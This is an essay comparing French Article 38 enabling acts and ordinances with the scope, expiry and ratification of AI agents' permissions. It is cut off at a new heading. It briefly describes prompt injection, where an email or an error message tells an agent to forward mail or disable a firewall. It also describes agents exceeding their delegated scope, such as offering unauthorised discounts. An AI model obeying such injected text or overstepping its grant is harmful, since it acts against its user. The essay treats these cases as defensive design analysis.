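# France's time-limited enabling acts as a model for expiring and ratifying AI agents' permissions

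## French enabling acts and AI agents' permissions

Article 38 of the French Constitution allows Parliament to lend part of its law-making power to the government for a limited time, through a statute called an enabling act (*loi d'habilitation*). The government can then issue ordinances (*ordonnances*) that rewrite tax law, labour law or criminal procedure, as Parliament could by statute. Afterwards the government must table a bill asking Parliament to ratify the ordinances, that is, to consent to them expressly.

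An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by using software tools, often over many steps without a person acting in between. Like a government acting under an enabling act, it uses powers that someone else has granted. Whoever gives it access to a mailbox, a code repository or a company's accounts must decide how far the access reaches, how long it lasts, what happens to the agent's work when the access ends, and who may undo that work later. French constitutional law has had answers to similar questions since 1958, with an important amendment in 2008, though this does not show that the answers are good or that they suit software.

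### The steps of Article 38

Four institutions take part. Parliament, made up of the National Assembly and the Senate, passes statutes. The government, led by the Prime Minister, runs the administration and drafts many of the bills Parliament considers. The Conseil d'État advises the government on draft texts and, as the highest administrative court, hears challenges to the government's acts. The Constitutional Council decides whether statutes comply with the Constitution.

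The government cannot normally make rules alone on subjects reserved for statute, such as taxes and criminal penalties. To do so, it must first ask Parliament for permission, and Article 38 requires that the request serve to carry out the government's programme. If Parliament agrees, it passes an enabling act, often as one article in a larger statute. In *Question écrite n° 89761*, the deputy Lionel Tardy (2015) asked how many such articles Parliament had adopted in the 2014–2015 session, and the government counted 42.

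An enabling act names with some precision the subjects on which the government may legislate, and it sets two time limits. The government may make ordinances only during the delegation period, and it must table a ratification bill by the filing deadline. Summaries of Article 38 sometimes merge the two limits.

Once the enabling act is in force, the government drafts an ordinance and must ask the Conseil d'État for an opinion on it, though it need not follow that opinion. Ministers then adopt the ordinance in the Council of Ministers, the cabinet meeting chaired by the President, and the President signs it. In 1986, however, President François Mitterrand refused to sign ordinances that Prime Minister Jacques Chirac wanted, and Chirac had to take the measures through Parliament instead.

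An ordinance comes into force on publication, before Parliament has voted on its text, and much can happen before that vote. On 23 March 2020, for example, Parliament gave the government three months to legislate on the effects of Covid-19. By 15 April the government had issued an ordinance requiring state employees on special leave to use up ten days of their time off. Five of those days fell between 16 March and 16 April, a period that was almost over when the ordinance was issued.

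Trade unions challenged that ordinance, and the Conseil d'État (2020) explained in its ruling that an enabling act temporarily widens the government's ordinary power to make regulations. An ordinance has the same reach as a statute, but until Parliament ratifies it, it remains an administrative act that people can contest before the Conseil d'État. Once the delegation period ends, only Parliament can amend or repeal the parts of the ordinance that belong to the domain of statute, unless it authorizes the government to do so through a new enabling act.

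The government must table its ratification bill by the filing deadline, but Article 38 does not require Parliament to debate the bill or vote on it. If Parliament ratifies the ordinance, the ordinance retroactively acquires the rank of statute. Since the 2008 amendment, ratification has had to be express. Before that, courts accepted that Parliament could ratify an ordinance merely by treating it as a statute in a later law.

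### The customs code, 2023–2026

France's rewrite of its customs code went through nearly all of these steps, and the Sénat lists the dates in its table of enabling acts and ordinances. In article 36 of Law 2023-610 of 18 July 2023, on customs powers, Parliament gave the government 36 months, until 18 July 2026, to redraft the legislative part of the code. The government would have three months from the publication of its ordinance to table a ratification bill.

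According to the explanatory memorandum in the Sénat's *Projet de loi ratifiant l'ordonnance n° 2026-265 du 8 avril 2026* (2026), the government was to rearrange customs law without changing its substance. It could depart from the existing text only for purposes such as complying with higher-ranking law, harmonising provisions, correcting errors and removing obsolete ones. It could also bring into the code certain rules on indirect taxes that were previously in two tax codes.

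The government used nearly 33 of the 36 months it had to issue the ordinance. It presented Ordinance 2026-265 on 8 April 2026 and published it on 11 April. The Ministère de l'Action et des Comptes publics, which is responsible for customs, announced in *Recodification* (2026) that the new code would apply from 1 May. Because the ordinance was published on 11 April, the government had to file a ratification bill by 11 July, a week before the delegation period was due to end. According to the ministry's *Projet de loi ratifiant la partie législative du code des douanes* (2026), the minister, David Amiel, presented the bill on 1 July. The government tabled it in the Senate the same day, ten days before the deadline.

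The government and a customs officers' union disagree about how open the drafting was. The Ministère de l'Action et des Comptes publics called it participatory and open, and said it had involved a representative panel of people who work with customs law. In *Requiem pour un code* (2026), the union Solidaires Douanes accused the government of forcing the code through without leaving members of Parliament time or room to act. It also reported that in a staff committee in September 2025, three union groups had voted against the code and two had abstained. The union is a party to the dispute, and Parliament had authorised the exercise in 2023. But the union has a point about the order of events, because the code had bound importers and customs officers for two months before Parliament received a bill to ratify it.

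Parliament's consent depends on the bill itself. Article 1 ratifies the ordinance in a single sentence, and nine more articles follow. The government describes article 2 as a correction of slips in the codification, and most of its more than forty items do correct slips, such as a wrong cross-reference, "chapter" where the code should read "book", or a stray capital letter. Item 16, however, is a completely new version of the rule on when customs may settle a case with an offender. The Conseil d'État devoted six paragraphs of its *Avis sur un projet de loi ratifiant l'ordonnance n° 2026-265* (2026) to that item alone. It found that the item clarified the law and kept the existing safeguards, but a reader who relied on the government's description of article 2 would not have known to check it.

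Later articles of the bill go beyond what the enabling act had allowed. The government could not codify the surviving parts of a 1967 statute on ships because article 36 did not cover them, so it asked Parliament to do that directly. It also asked Parliament to make customs officers' access to data held by airlines, freight carriers and postal services more effective. A member of Parliament who wants to examine the bill before voting has to read a whole code, a long list of corrections to it, and several provisions that were never in the ordinance.

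As of 25 August 2026, the Sénat had recorded no ratifying law. Eight weeks in summer is little evidence of whether Parliament will act, even though the government chose the accelerated procedure for the bill. While the bill is pending, the code stays in force but the repairs in article 2 do not take effect. Since 18 July, the government has been unable to make the repairs that touch the domain of statute without Parliament.

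### What makes an ordinance lapse

Under Article 38, an ordinance lapses if the government fails to table a ratification bill by the filing deadline. Once the bill is tabled, the ordinance can remain in force for years without a vote. Article 38 is often summarized incorrectly as saying that an ordinance expires unless Parliament ratifies it in time.

Parliament does not have to ratify an ordinance, but if it does, it must do so expressly. The government's reply to Tardy is easy to misread on this point because it lists express ratification by the two houses among the conditions for legislating by ordinance, along with an authorisation with a precise scope, a limited delegation period, and lapse if no ratification bill arrives in time.

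Article 74-1 of the French Constitution contains the stricter rule that Article 38 lacks. It lets the government extend existing legislation to overseas territories by ordinance, but those ordinances lapse if Parliament has not ratified them within eighteen months.

The difference matters to anyone who wants to borrow the mechanism. Under Article 74-1, the measure lapses if Parliament, the delegator, does nothing, whereas under Article 38 it stays in force as long as the government, the delegate, takes the required step, which it has every reason to do. Governments sometimes miss the deadline, as apparently happened with a 2024 ordinance on land registration. Parliament also sometimes ratifies quickly. In May 2025 the government published two ordinances on rebuilding Mayotte after cyclone Chido, and the Sénat records their ratification in a law that August. But Parliament has never voted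 to ratify most of the recent ordinances, and they remain in force.

### How an AI agent holds authority

A language model on its own produces text. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools such as a database, a mail account or a command line. According to Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, the model receives definitions of the available tools and generates a structured request to use one. A host program executes the request and returns the result to the model, where it can affect the next step. They call each request a tool invocation, a term that covers harmless requests, such as looking something up, as well as those that send money or delete files. They cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way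 of connecting models to outside software.

An agent has only the authority that people pass down to it. Surapani and colleagues propose a hierarchy that starts with the human user who asks for something. The operator comes next and is the organisation that configures the agent, sets its policies and supplies its credentials. The main agent follows, then any sub-agents that do parts of its work, and finally the services that carry out the requests. Problems can arise even between the top two levels. A user may ask for something that the operator forbids, or the operator may have connected a tool that this user has no right to use.

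People usually give an agent permissions, or grants, in one of a few forms. An access token is a string of characters that a program sends to a service, much like a password. The service checks the token and allows whatever it covers, which might include reading a calendar but not editing it. Many tokens expire after a set time. A session permission lets the agent do certain things until the current working session ends. With an approval prompt, a person allows or refuses an action before the agent takes it. Some products also offer an "always allow" button, which stores a rule that lets the agent take actions of that type without asking again.

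AI agents' permissions end in different ways. Approval of a single action ends once the agent has acted. Session permissions end when the session closes, and a token stops working on its expiry date, if it has one. An "always allow" rule usually has no end date, so it stays in force until someone deletes it.

A valid token establishes who is making a request (authentication), but does not by itself establish whether that request is permitted (authorization). Suppose an agent has a token for its user's mailbox, and an incoming message tells it to forward the rest of the mail to a stranger. If the agent complies, the token is genuine and the service detects nothing wrong, though the user never asked for any forwarding. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which an intermediary uses its authority on behalf of someone who has no right to it. Surapani and colleagues therefore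 want software to check every invocation against what the user delegated, instead of relying on a broad credential issued at the start. French judges take a similar view of ordinances. An enabling act does not validate everything the government does while it is in force, and according to the Conseil d'État an ordinance may change or set aside statutes only within the limits of the authorization.

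A lasting result is something an agent leaves behind that still has effect after its grant ends. Suppose a shop owner gives an agent one week's access to the accounts to chase unpaid invoices, and the agent sets up a scheduled job that emails late payers every Monday. On Friday the access token expires. If the accounting service runs scheduled jobs under its own authority, the emails keep going out, perhaps for years, although the agent can no longer open the accounts. New settings and new credentials can be lasting results too. An ordinance outlives the delegation period in much the same way.

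### An argument with four premises

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) already uses human institutions as a guide for AI delegation. It treats delegation as a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability as well as work, and draws on theories of organisation for, among other things, the principal-agent problem, in which the delegate's motives differ from the delegator's, and the span of control, the number of subordinates one manager can effectively oversee. Article 38 adds an example from public law, with fixed dates and a written consequence for missing one of them. Its parts correspond roughly to parts of an agent's permissions.

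| Article 38 | The customs code | An AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Enabling act | Law 2023-610, article 36 | The grant, with its scope and conditions |
| Delegation period | 36 months, to 18 July 2026 | The time during which the agent may use the grant |
| Ordinance | Ordinance 2026-265 | A lasting result, such as a scheduled job |
| Filing deadline | 11 July 2026 | The date by which the agent must submit its lasting results to the user |
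| Ratification | None recorded by 25 August 2026 | The user's express consent to keep them |
| Protection from challenge | Would follow ratification | Limits on who may reopen the matter afterwards, and on what grounds |

The case for copying the mechanism can then run as follows.

1. A delegated power is safer if it ends by itself.
2. Its results should last only if the delegator consents to them.
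3. The delegator examines the results before consenting.
4. What the delegator has examined may be protected from later challenge.

If all four hold, people should give agents permissions that expire, let lasting results lapse unless someone ratifies them, and leave ratified results largely alone.

Premise 1 can hold without the others, because an expired token is useless to a thief whether or not anyone reviewed what the agent did with it. Premises 2 and 4 are recommendations, and both depend on premise 3, which is a claim about how delegators behave. If users consent without looking, asking for their consent adds a step but very little safety, and protection does harm by shielding mistakes that nobody has looked for.

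French practice supports some of the four premises better than others. The delegation period does end automatically. Premise 2 describes Article 74-1 better than Article 38, under which the customs code needed only a ratification bill tabled on time to stay in force. Premise 3 is doubtful because Parliament seldom ratifies, and the customs bill suggests that even a conscientious member would find the examination hard.

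Two differences between governments and agents affect how far the argument applies. The first is that much of what agents do can't be undone, which leaves nothing to ratify. Tomašev and colleagues give the examples of a financial trade, a deleted database and an email to an outsider. A filing deadline doesn't help with such actions, so a person or a program has to check them before the agent acts. Premises 2 to 4 concern only results that someone can still withdraw.

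The other difference is quantity. The customs code reached Parliament as one bill after almost three years of work, with a published opinion from the Conseil d'État. An agent may create a dozen lasting results in an afternoon, and its user may be running several agents at once. Tomašev and colleagues consider it an open question how many agents a human expert can reliably oversee without excessive fatigue, and premise 3 depends on the answer.

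## Setting the scope of a delegation

A delegator who can't examine everything a delegate produces can at least limit what the delegate may do. This limit, the scope of the delegation, has four parts. The subject is what the delegate may act on, such as customs law or a company's accounts. The purpose is the result the delegator wants. The permitted measures are the kinds of change the delegate may make to the subject. The fourth part is whether the delegate may pass any of its power to others.

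For the shop owner whose agent chases unpaid invoices, the accounts are the subject of the delegation and payment is its purpose. The owner presumably wants the agent to send reminders but not offer discounts, even though a discount might get an invoice paid faster. The owner may never have thought about whether the agent can hand the letter-writing to a second agent. An access token for the accounts settles very little of this, because an ordinary token has no place for a limit like "only to get late invoices paid".

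### How precisely the government must ask

The Constitution contains little on scope. Article 38 lets the government ask for power to carry out "its programme", a phrase the Constitutional Council interpreted in January 1977 in decision 76-72 DC. Parliament had just allowed the government to redraw, by ordinance, the constituencies of the French Territory of the Afars and the Issas, now Djibouti. The Council held that when the government tables an enabling bill, it must tell Parliament precisely what purpose its planned measures serve. The ruling is included in the Sénat's *Régime juridique et contentieux des ordonnances*, a file for candidates in its recruitment examination.

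The Constitution also uses "programme" more loosely, for the general policies on which a Prime Minister seeks the confidence of the National Assembly. The Constitutional Council rejected that meaning because a programme that general would have extended the procedure without definite limits, at Parliament's expense. It would also have made no allowance for emergencies, which a government can't foresee when it sets out its programme.

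In June 1986, in decision 86-207 DC, the Constitutional Council added that the government must state the field in which it plans to act. Opposition deputies had objected that the government did not know what it wanted, since it had told Parliament that a senior official would draft proposals for the new competition law. The Council rejected the objection. It held that the government must define its purposes precisely but need not disclose the content of its ordinances, which may depend on studies whose conclusions will come later.

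The Constitutional Council did not require much precision either. One article of the 1986 act authorised measures "necessary" for the development of employment, and senators complained of phrases in it such as "certain obstacles" and "certain zones", but the Council found it precise enough. Perhaps it helped that the article stated a purpose and listed five kinds of measure the government could take to achieve it, such as exempting employers of young people from social charges or easing the rules on part-time work.

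Another article aimed at a new competition law and greater freedom for companies to manage their affairs. Read literally, those words could cover much of civil, commercial, criminal and labour law. The Constitutional Council let the article stand but interpreted it narrowly, relying partly on what ministers had told Parliament. It held that the government could change only specific rules on mergers, competition and prices, and on related offences.

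Thirty years later, in decision 2016-745 DC of January 2017, the Constitutional Council struck down an enabling provision because Parliament had not specified its purposes well enough. The provision authorised the government to require official permission for opening a private school, where founders previously had only to file a declaration. The Council agreed that Parliament had defined the field precisely. But Parliament had left the government to specify, without guidance, the grounds on which officials could refuse permission, and the Council found this insufficient given the possible harm to the freedom of education. It seems to expect more precision when an ordinance could restrict a freedom than when the subject is prices or part-time work.

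Delegators can also balance a broad subject with narrow limits on the permitted measures. In 1999 Parliament let the government complete nine legal codes by ordinance, but only by gathering existing statutes together. The government could not change their substance, apart from a few exceptions that the act defined strictly. Parliament used the same design for the customs code in 2023. Similarly, an agent might be allowed to reorganise an entire document archive but not to delete or rewrite anything in it.

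Some limits apply however Parliament words the enabling act. The government cannot use the act to make budget acts, social security financing acts or organic laws (laws that supplement the Constitution). The enabling act also cannot exempt the government from constitutional rules.

The scope of an enabling act can restrict Parliament too. Under Article 41, the government or the president of the house concerned may have a member's bill or amendment ruled inadmissible if it conflicts with a current delegation. The government doesn't have to object, and in December 1986 it let Parliament amend a competition ordinance before the delegation period had ended. Users of AI agents rarely accept even an optional restriction like this. They keep editing the same files as the agent, so each can overwrite the other's work without exceeding its powers.

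### How Parliament narrows requests

Parliament can refuse an enabling request outright. The Senate's *Ordonnances prises sur le fondement de l'article 38 de la Constitution*, a statistical study of the years 2007 to 2022, counts 90 refusals between April 2019 and May 2022, 62.2 percent of them by the Senate. In 38 cases, Parliament wrote the provisions the government wanted directly into the statute under discussion instead of delegating the power to write them. The study puts such cases at 65.6 percent of refusals, which would be 59 of the 90, so one of its figures must be wrong.

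Parliament refused 90 requests in three years, but 35 of them concerned a single 2020 bill on the health crisis and Brexit. It granted 392 requests over the full five-year term from 2017 to 2022, or about 78 a year. At that rate, it would have granted roughly 240 in three years. These figures suggest that it refused about one request in four, but the true rate is probably lower because the many Covid grants fell within the same three years as the refusals.

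Members don't always get much time to consider a request. Since 2007, the government has introduced 28.7 percent of enabling provisions by amendment, when Parliament was already debating the bill. The subjects of ordinances have also become more varied. They once were largely European directives, codification and overseas territories, but by 2022 only about one in four ordinances had any of these as its main subject. The government's emergency ordinances of 2020 affected 35 codes.

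### Works councils in 2020

One of those emergency measures shows how a government can stay within the subject of an enabling act and still exceed its scope. French companies above a certain size have a works council (*comité social et économique*), an elected staff body that the employer must inform and consult before taking certain decisions. The law sets a minimum notice period for sending members the agenda, and other rules set how long the council and any expert it appoints have to do their work.

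In the act of 23 March 2020, Parliament gave the government two powers that seemed relevant. The government could change how employers informed and consulted staff bodies so that those bodies could give their opinions within the time allowed. It could also adapt, interrupt, suspend or postpone the end of various legal time limits that people might miss during the epidemic.

The government wanted business to restart quickly. According to the Conseil d'État's *n° 441031* (2021), the ruling that ended the affair, the government used an ordinance of 22 April, amended on 2 May, to shorten the notice for decisions that responded to the epidemic. Employers needed to send the agenda only two days before a works council meeting, or three days for a central works council. A decree of 2 May shortened the periods for consultation and expert reports. An employer who had already begun a consultation could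 break it off and start again under the shorter periods. The government excluded redundancies of ten or more employees within thirty days, and one type of collective agreement.

The union confederation CGT-FO challenged the decree on 4 June. On 16 June the union federation Solidaires and a lawyers' union challenged both the ordinance and the decree. The Conseil d'État ruled on 19 May 2021. It read the enabling act together with the government's explanatory memorandum and the parliamentary debates, and concluded that Parliament had allowed the government to organise consultations remotely and to declare a moratorium that pushed deadlines back. The act did not let the government shorten the periods for consultation or expert reports.

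The Conseil d'État therefore annulled the whole article of the ordinance on works councils. It also annulled the decree, which the government had issued only because of that article. French courts treat an annulled act as if it had never existed, but they may preserve its past effects when undoing them would cause manifestly excessive harm. The labour minister cited only possible compensation claims over past consultations, and the Conseil d'État preserved none of these effects.

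The government kept to works councils, which Parliament had named in the act, and at least arguably to Parliament's purpose of dealing with the economic effects of Covid-19. It exceeded the delegation only in the measure it chose. A delegator who checked only whether the government had kept to works councils and the epidemic would have missed this.

The shortened periods applied to consultations beginning between 3 May and 23 August 2020, so the Conseil d'État annulled the rules almost nine months after they had stopped applying to new consultations. It had also annulled parts of another ordinance for the same fault in February 2021, as Carpentier (2025) notes in *Le contentieux des ordonnances de l'article 38*.

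### Grants with conditions

Engineers who design permissions for AI agents have begun to distinguish similar parts of a grant. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) starts from the contract-law idea of delegation as a transfer of duties and defines six types of delegation for agents. A designer can combine several types in one grant.

| Type of delegation | What limits the agent | Example |
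|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing beyond the user's own permissions | The agent acts as the user |
| Scoped | A subset of the user's actions or resources | It may edit proposals but not budgets |
| Conditional | A fact that must be true when the agent acts | It may read the mailbox only from inside the company network |
| Depth-bounded | How many times agents may pass the power on | Zero forbids it, and one allows a single step |
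| Temporal | A start or end time | The grant is valid for one hour |
| Group | The consent of several people | A set number of named approvers must agree |

In their system, software checks the conditions whenever the agent asks for something. Suppose Bob delegates to an agent for one hour, and the agent is working in an engineering department session. It may open a folder if Bob may open it, the hour has not run out, and the folder belongs to engineering. If any of these stops being true, the agent loses access immediately. The contents of an ordinary access token, by contrast, do not change after a service issues it.

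Ibrahim and Li prefer to limit the resources an agent can reach, since agents can trigger too many different operations for anyone to list all the permitted ones. This is sensible, but such limits don't control how an agent changes the resources it can reach. In the works-council case, the government changed rules it had permission to change, but in a direction Parliament had not allowed. Similarly, an agent with permission to edit a settings file can lengthen or shorten the interval between backups, and checking which file it opened won't reveal which it did.

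Some software tries to fill this gap with the purpose of the grant. In their survey of recent methods, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) describe Task Shield, which checks whether each proposed action contributes to the user's task. In their view, irrelevance is a reason to block an action, but a relevant action still needs permission. French law works in much the same way. Shorter consultations served the government's aim of restarting business, but they were still unlawful.

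Conditions can also concern the agent itself. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) propose requiring online platforms to admit a user's agent if it is certified as meeting certain requirements, such as keeping auditable records and respecting limits on the number of requests. Platforms could still refuse other agents, and a certified agent could do only what its user may do in the account. The proposal rests on an economic model with illustrative simulations, so it offers little evidence about how certification would work in practice.

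A condition on a delegation is useless if it is lost before the software enforces it. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who lets an agent send one particular summary to Alice. The system records this correctly but then issues a credential that permits sending any mail. The mail service would accept the credential as valid and deliver any document to anyone. The credentials and checks preserve the user's decision only if they allow no effects beyond those the user approved. In this example, the designers must either give the mail service the limits on document and recipient or enforce them before the request reaches it.

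### Passing authority on

An agent often gives parts of its task to other agents, and the limits on the original grant must then apply to them too. The usual principle is attenuation: each agent may pass on at most the authority it holds. Some systems enforce this cryptographically, letting an agent add restrictions to a credential but not remove them. A depth limit can also restrict the length of the delegation chain.

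To apply attenuation, software must be able to tell which of two scopes is narrower. A folder is clearly narrower than the workspace that contains it, but it is less clear whether permission to edit a budget is narrower than permission to email a supplier. Ibrahim and Li leave such comparisons to the people who write the rules in each domain.

Attenuation is better at keeping agents within the limits of a grant than at keeping them to its purpose. Tomašev and colleagues warn about long delegation chains in which each agent carries out any instruction that doesn't plainly break a rule. If the first agent slightly misunderstands what the user wanted, the others can pass the error along without exceeding their permissions. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question an ambiguous instruction or ask a person to verify it, even when it looks safe.

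Agents can also exceed a user's limit together even when each stays within its own. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user wants an agent to buy one item, and the agent delegates to two purchasing agents, allowing each to buy one. These grants satisfy attenuation because neither purchasing agent receives more authority than the original agent had, but the user may end up with two items.

The simplest fix is to divide the limit so that the parts never add up to more than the whole, but this wastes authority. If an agent splits a budget of 100 euros equally between two others, neither can buy an item for 80 euros, although the user would have allowed it. Zhou and Zhang suggest a shared record instead. An agent reserves an item before buying it, and the system checks and reserves in one indivisible step, so a second agent cannot reserve the same item.

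Even a single agent can exceed the limit by buying the same item twice. Suppose a shop's server doesn't answer in time and the agent sends the order again, although the first order went through. Ordinary software handles this by giving both attempts the same identifier, so that the shop can ignore the duplicate. But an agent may respond to the delay by ordering from another shop, which won't recognise the identifier. Until someone confirms what happened to the first order, the system should treat the item as possibly bought.

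France has not solved the problem of delegations accumulating. The Constitutional Council held in 1986 that the government needs only to meet the conditions in Article 38 and obtain the President's signature, and neither requirement limits the total number of enabling acts. The total can therefore keep growing even if each request is precise. By the Sénat's count, ordinances made up 58.5 percent of all texts in the domain of statute between 2017 and 2022, and over 72 percent in 2020. Someone who approves an agent's requests one at a time can likewise lose track of how much they have approved in total.

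### "Fix the deployment"

Suppose a company puts a new version of its website on its servers and the site won't start. A developer tells an agent to "fix the deployment". The cause might be a mistyped setting, an expired password, a full disk or a damaged database, so nobody, including the agent, can list the necessary steps in advance.

Under French law, the government need not know what its ordinances will contain when it asks for the power to make them, and may wait for the results of studies. The developer's instruction can therefore still be compared to an enabling act, even if the developer does not yet know what the agent will have to do. The instruction's defect is that it states a purpose but barely defines a field. It leaves unclear whether "the deployment" includes the database, a server that another team also uses, or the company's contract with its hosting provider. The private-schools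 provision had the opposite defect, since its field was clear but its purpose was not.

The employment article of 1986 is a better pattern. Following it, the developer could tell the agent to get the site running again and, for that purpose, let it read the logs, change this service's settings, restart the service or return to the previous version. The developer could also forbid changes to the database and require the agent to ask before doing anything else. These instructions set the subject and the permitted measures without listing the steps of the repair.

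The agent may still find that it needs more permissions. Zhou and Zhang recommend first authorising it to explore within limits. It then looks for a plan *π* that does the job well enough and for which *A(π)* ⊆ *G*, where *A(π)* is the set of permissions the plan requires and *G* is the set the agent already holds. It asks for more only if it finds no such plan. Returning to the previous version might meet this condition, but repairing the database would not. An agent that considered only the database repair could request exactly the permissions that repair needs and still be asking for too much.

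Information the agent reads during a task can inform its choices but can't widen its permissions. If a trusted directory shows which server runs the site, the agent may use that to choose among the servers it already has permission to change. An instruction in an error message to turn off the firewall doesn't authorise the agent to do so, just as the instruction in the email didn't authorise an agent to forward its user's mail.

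The comparison with France is weakest on interpretation. When the Conseil d'État had to decide what Parliament meant by changing how employers consult works councils, it could consult a memorandum and a record of debates. A three-word instruction to an agent has no such record, though earlier messages and company policies may help. The agent also has to interpret the instruction in seconds, perhaps at night with the site down, when the developer is strongly tempted to allow everything. A sensible default would be to read a vague grant narrowly, as the Constitutional Council did with the competition article.

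### Who finds the excess

In 2020 the unions and lawyers who objected had an interest in the rules and could ask a court to annul them. An agent's user can object too, and knows better than anyone what the instruction meant. But the user may not notice that the agent has exceeded it, or may be pleased with the result. For example, a shop owner whose agent offers unauthorised discounts might be delighted by how quickly the invoices get paid.

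Software can block an action that exceeds the delegation before it happens, which the Conseil d'État could not do, but only if someone has put the limit into a form the software can check. It can enforce a rule against opening the database if it can identify which operations reach the database and the agent cannot bypass the check. It cannot check a limit such as "only what is needed to fix the deployment", because applying that limit takes the kind of judgement the Conseil d'État exercised when it decided that a power to postpone deadlines did not include a power to shorten them.

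Ibrahim and Li accept that preventing all misuse is impractical, and want systems to keep a record that people can later use to establish why an agent could act on a resource for a given user. Someone still has to read the record and decide. The operator that runs the agent has a conflict of interest, because it chose the agent's settings and may have to pay for the agent's mistakes. A colleague whose server the agent broke would have more reason to complain, much as the unions did, but usually has neither a copy of the grant nor anyone independent to complain to. A company could provide both by storing the original instruction with the record of the agent's actions and naming a reviewer who did not issue the grant.

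## Time limits on the delegated power

Getting rid of the works-council rules took a complaint from unions and lawyers and eleven months in court. The government's delegated power, by contrast, ends when the delegation period closes, even if nobody complains or is paying attention. This is the appeal of the first premise, that a delegated power is safer if it ends by itself.

"Expiry" can mean three things. Suppose an online shop owner lets an agent raise the prices of 400 products by 5 percent. The agent's power to act ends when it can no longer raise any more prices. Its power to amend ends when it can no longer change the prices it has already raised. The results end if the old prices come back. The owner may want one of these without the others, for example to stop the agent from repricing more products but let it correct its mistakes for another day.

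Under Article 38, the government loses its power to issue or amend ordinances when the delegation period closes. Ordinances already issued stay in force unless the government misses the deadline for filing a ratification bill.

### Why the government can't amend its own ordinances

The bar on later amendment in the third paragraph of Article 38 covers only matters in the domain of statute. An ordinance may also contain minor rules that the government could have made by decree, and the government can still change those by decree.

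Dutheillet de Lamothe (2020), in *Une remise en cause du droit de ratification du Parlement*, argued that this paragraph only enforces the delegation period. Without it, a government could publish a short ordinance in time and then rewrite it for years. Other lawyers have concluded from the same paragraph that an act that can change statutes, and that only a statute can change, must itself have the value of a statute. Dutheillet de Lamothe thought this contradicted the simpler and much older reading. The disagreement matters mainly for challenges, since the end of the period also changes the procedure for some constitutional complaints, as Carpentier explains.

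The bar on changing an ordinance after the delegation period also protects bad provisions. One ordinance let the state's representative in French Guiana authorise doctors to practise there who did not meet mainland France's nationality or diploma conditions. According to *Régime des ordonnances non ratifiées* (2008), the national council of the medical profession asked the government to repeal the provision after the delegation period had ended, without success. The Conseil d'État ruled on the case in December 2006. The justice minister confirmed in 2010, in a reply to the deputy Pierre Morel-A-L'Huissier (*Question écrite n° 63319*), that the bar covers repeal as well as amendment. The council therefore needed to persuade Parliament to act, as the government now must if it wants to correct the slips in the customs code.

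A bar like this would suit results that people have started to rely on. Once the shop owner has checked the new prices and printed a catalogue, the agent shouldn't be able to change those prices without the owner knowing. But many mistakes are found only after the work is finished, and the owner must then correct them by hand or give the agent a new grant. A new grant is usually better than leaving the old one open in case of mistakes, because the owner can limit it to the correction.

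Ordinary software permissions rarely separate the power to act from the power to amend earlier actions. A token that lets an agent edit a shop's prices covers both prices it has never touched and those it set last week. Both powers end when the token expires, but a later permission may restore them by accident. If the shop's software has a single permission for everything on a product page, an owner who later asks the agent to add photographs also lets it change prices again. In France, by contrast, a new enabling act on fisheries would not let the government amend the customs code.

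### How long French delegations last

Article 38 requires a time limit but sets no maximum. From 2007 to 2022, the delegation period averaged about 11 months, by the Sénat's count, and the most common length was 12 months. The average fell from nearly 12 months in the first two presidential terms of the period to ten in the third because Parliament limited 86 of the 94 Covid-19 delegations to three months. Excluding the health-crisis laws, the third-term average was 12 months and ten days.

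The periods ranged from one month, for urgent matters such as postponing the second round of the municipal elections, to 36 months. Parliament granted three 36-month periods between 2007 and 2017, and the government used only one of them. The Sénat concluded that such long periods suit ordinances poorly. Three cases are a small sample, however, and the government later used almost all of the 36 months it received for the customs code.

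A French delegation ends on a set date, whether or not the government has finished its work. Until then, the government can use it more than once. Article 11 of the emergency act of March 2020, for example, was the basis for 59 ordinances.

Parliament can shorten the period the government requests but usually leaves it unchanged. Between 2007 and 2022, it altered 14.1 percent of the periods it granted, and 89.9 percent of those changes were cuts, averaging 4.8 months. Parliament made changes more often in the last of the three parliamentary terms, but the Senate attributes most of the increase to two acts. Even in that term, the government asked for an average of ten months and 25 days and received ten months and two days. In 2019, a Senate committee halved a 24-month period in a transport bill because the subject was so broad, but the National Assembly restored the full 24 months.

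A constitutional bill before the Assemblée nationale would have capped delegations at twelve months, and a later amendment there proposed the same cap, but Article 38 still sets no maximum. A twelve-month cap would make the government return to Parliament sooner, but it would also have ruled out the customs code's timetable. Redrafting a whole code without changing its substance is probably among the safer uses of a long delegation.

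The time limit hasn't made ordinances quick either. The Sénat's *Étude relative aux ordonnances prises sur le fondement de l'article 38* gives an average of 466 days from the government's request for an enabling act to the publication of the ordinance. Parliament took 250 days to adopt an ordinary statute in its 2020–2021 session. The comparison is a little unfair to the government, which normally drafts a bill before the 250 days begin but drafts most of an ordinance after making its request. Still, the figures don't support delegating for the sake of speed.

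The best French evidence for the first premise comes from delegations that the government never used. There were 22 of these in the 2007–2012 term, or 12.2 percent of the total, and 38 in the next. In 2017 Parliament let the government create, by ordinance, a system of loans and guarantees for election campaigns. The period ran out on 15 June 2018, so the power had already expired when the justice minister confirmed a month later that the government had dropped the plan. People forget about permissions they no longer need, and an automatic end date removes those permissions without anyone having to revoke them.

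### Extending a delegation

A government that is running out of time can ask Parliament for more. In March 2014, Parliament added twelve months to two 18-month delegations on overseas territories, and the government published both ordinances that year. Parliament can also renew a delegation repeatedly without getting a result. In 2010, 2012 and 2016, it authorised the government to write a civil service code by ordinance. The government had still not produced one when Parliament authorised it again in 2019.

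In March 2020 Parliament for the first time added four months to every delegation period still running, through one article of the Covid-19 emergency act. The extension covered about 90 delegations, most of them unrelated to the epidemic. Thirty came from the transport act of 2019 and twelve from an act on the health system. Another concerned access to the senior civil service, and the government used it in June 2021 to replace the École nationale d'administration, the school for senior officials. Twelve of the extended delegations still produced no ordinance.

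Members of Parliament had set those periods one by one, sometimes after arguing about them, and then extended them all at once. The extension was only four months and was understandable during an epidemic, but an end date gives little protection if the delegator can move it so easily. A company might do the same during an outage by extending every agent's token so that nothing else breaks. It would be safer to list the grants, drop those nobody can explain, and give each of the others its own new date, although people who have to renew permissions too often may stop reading them.

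### When the delegate changes

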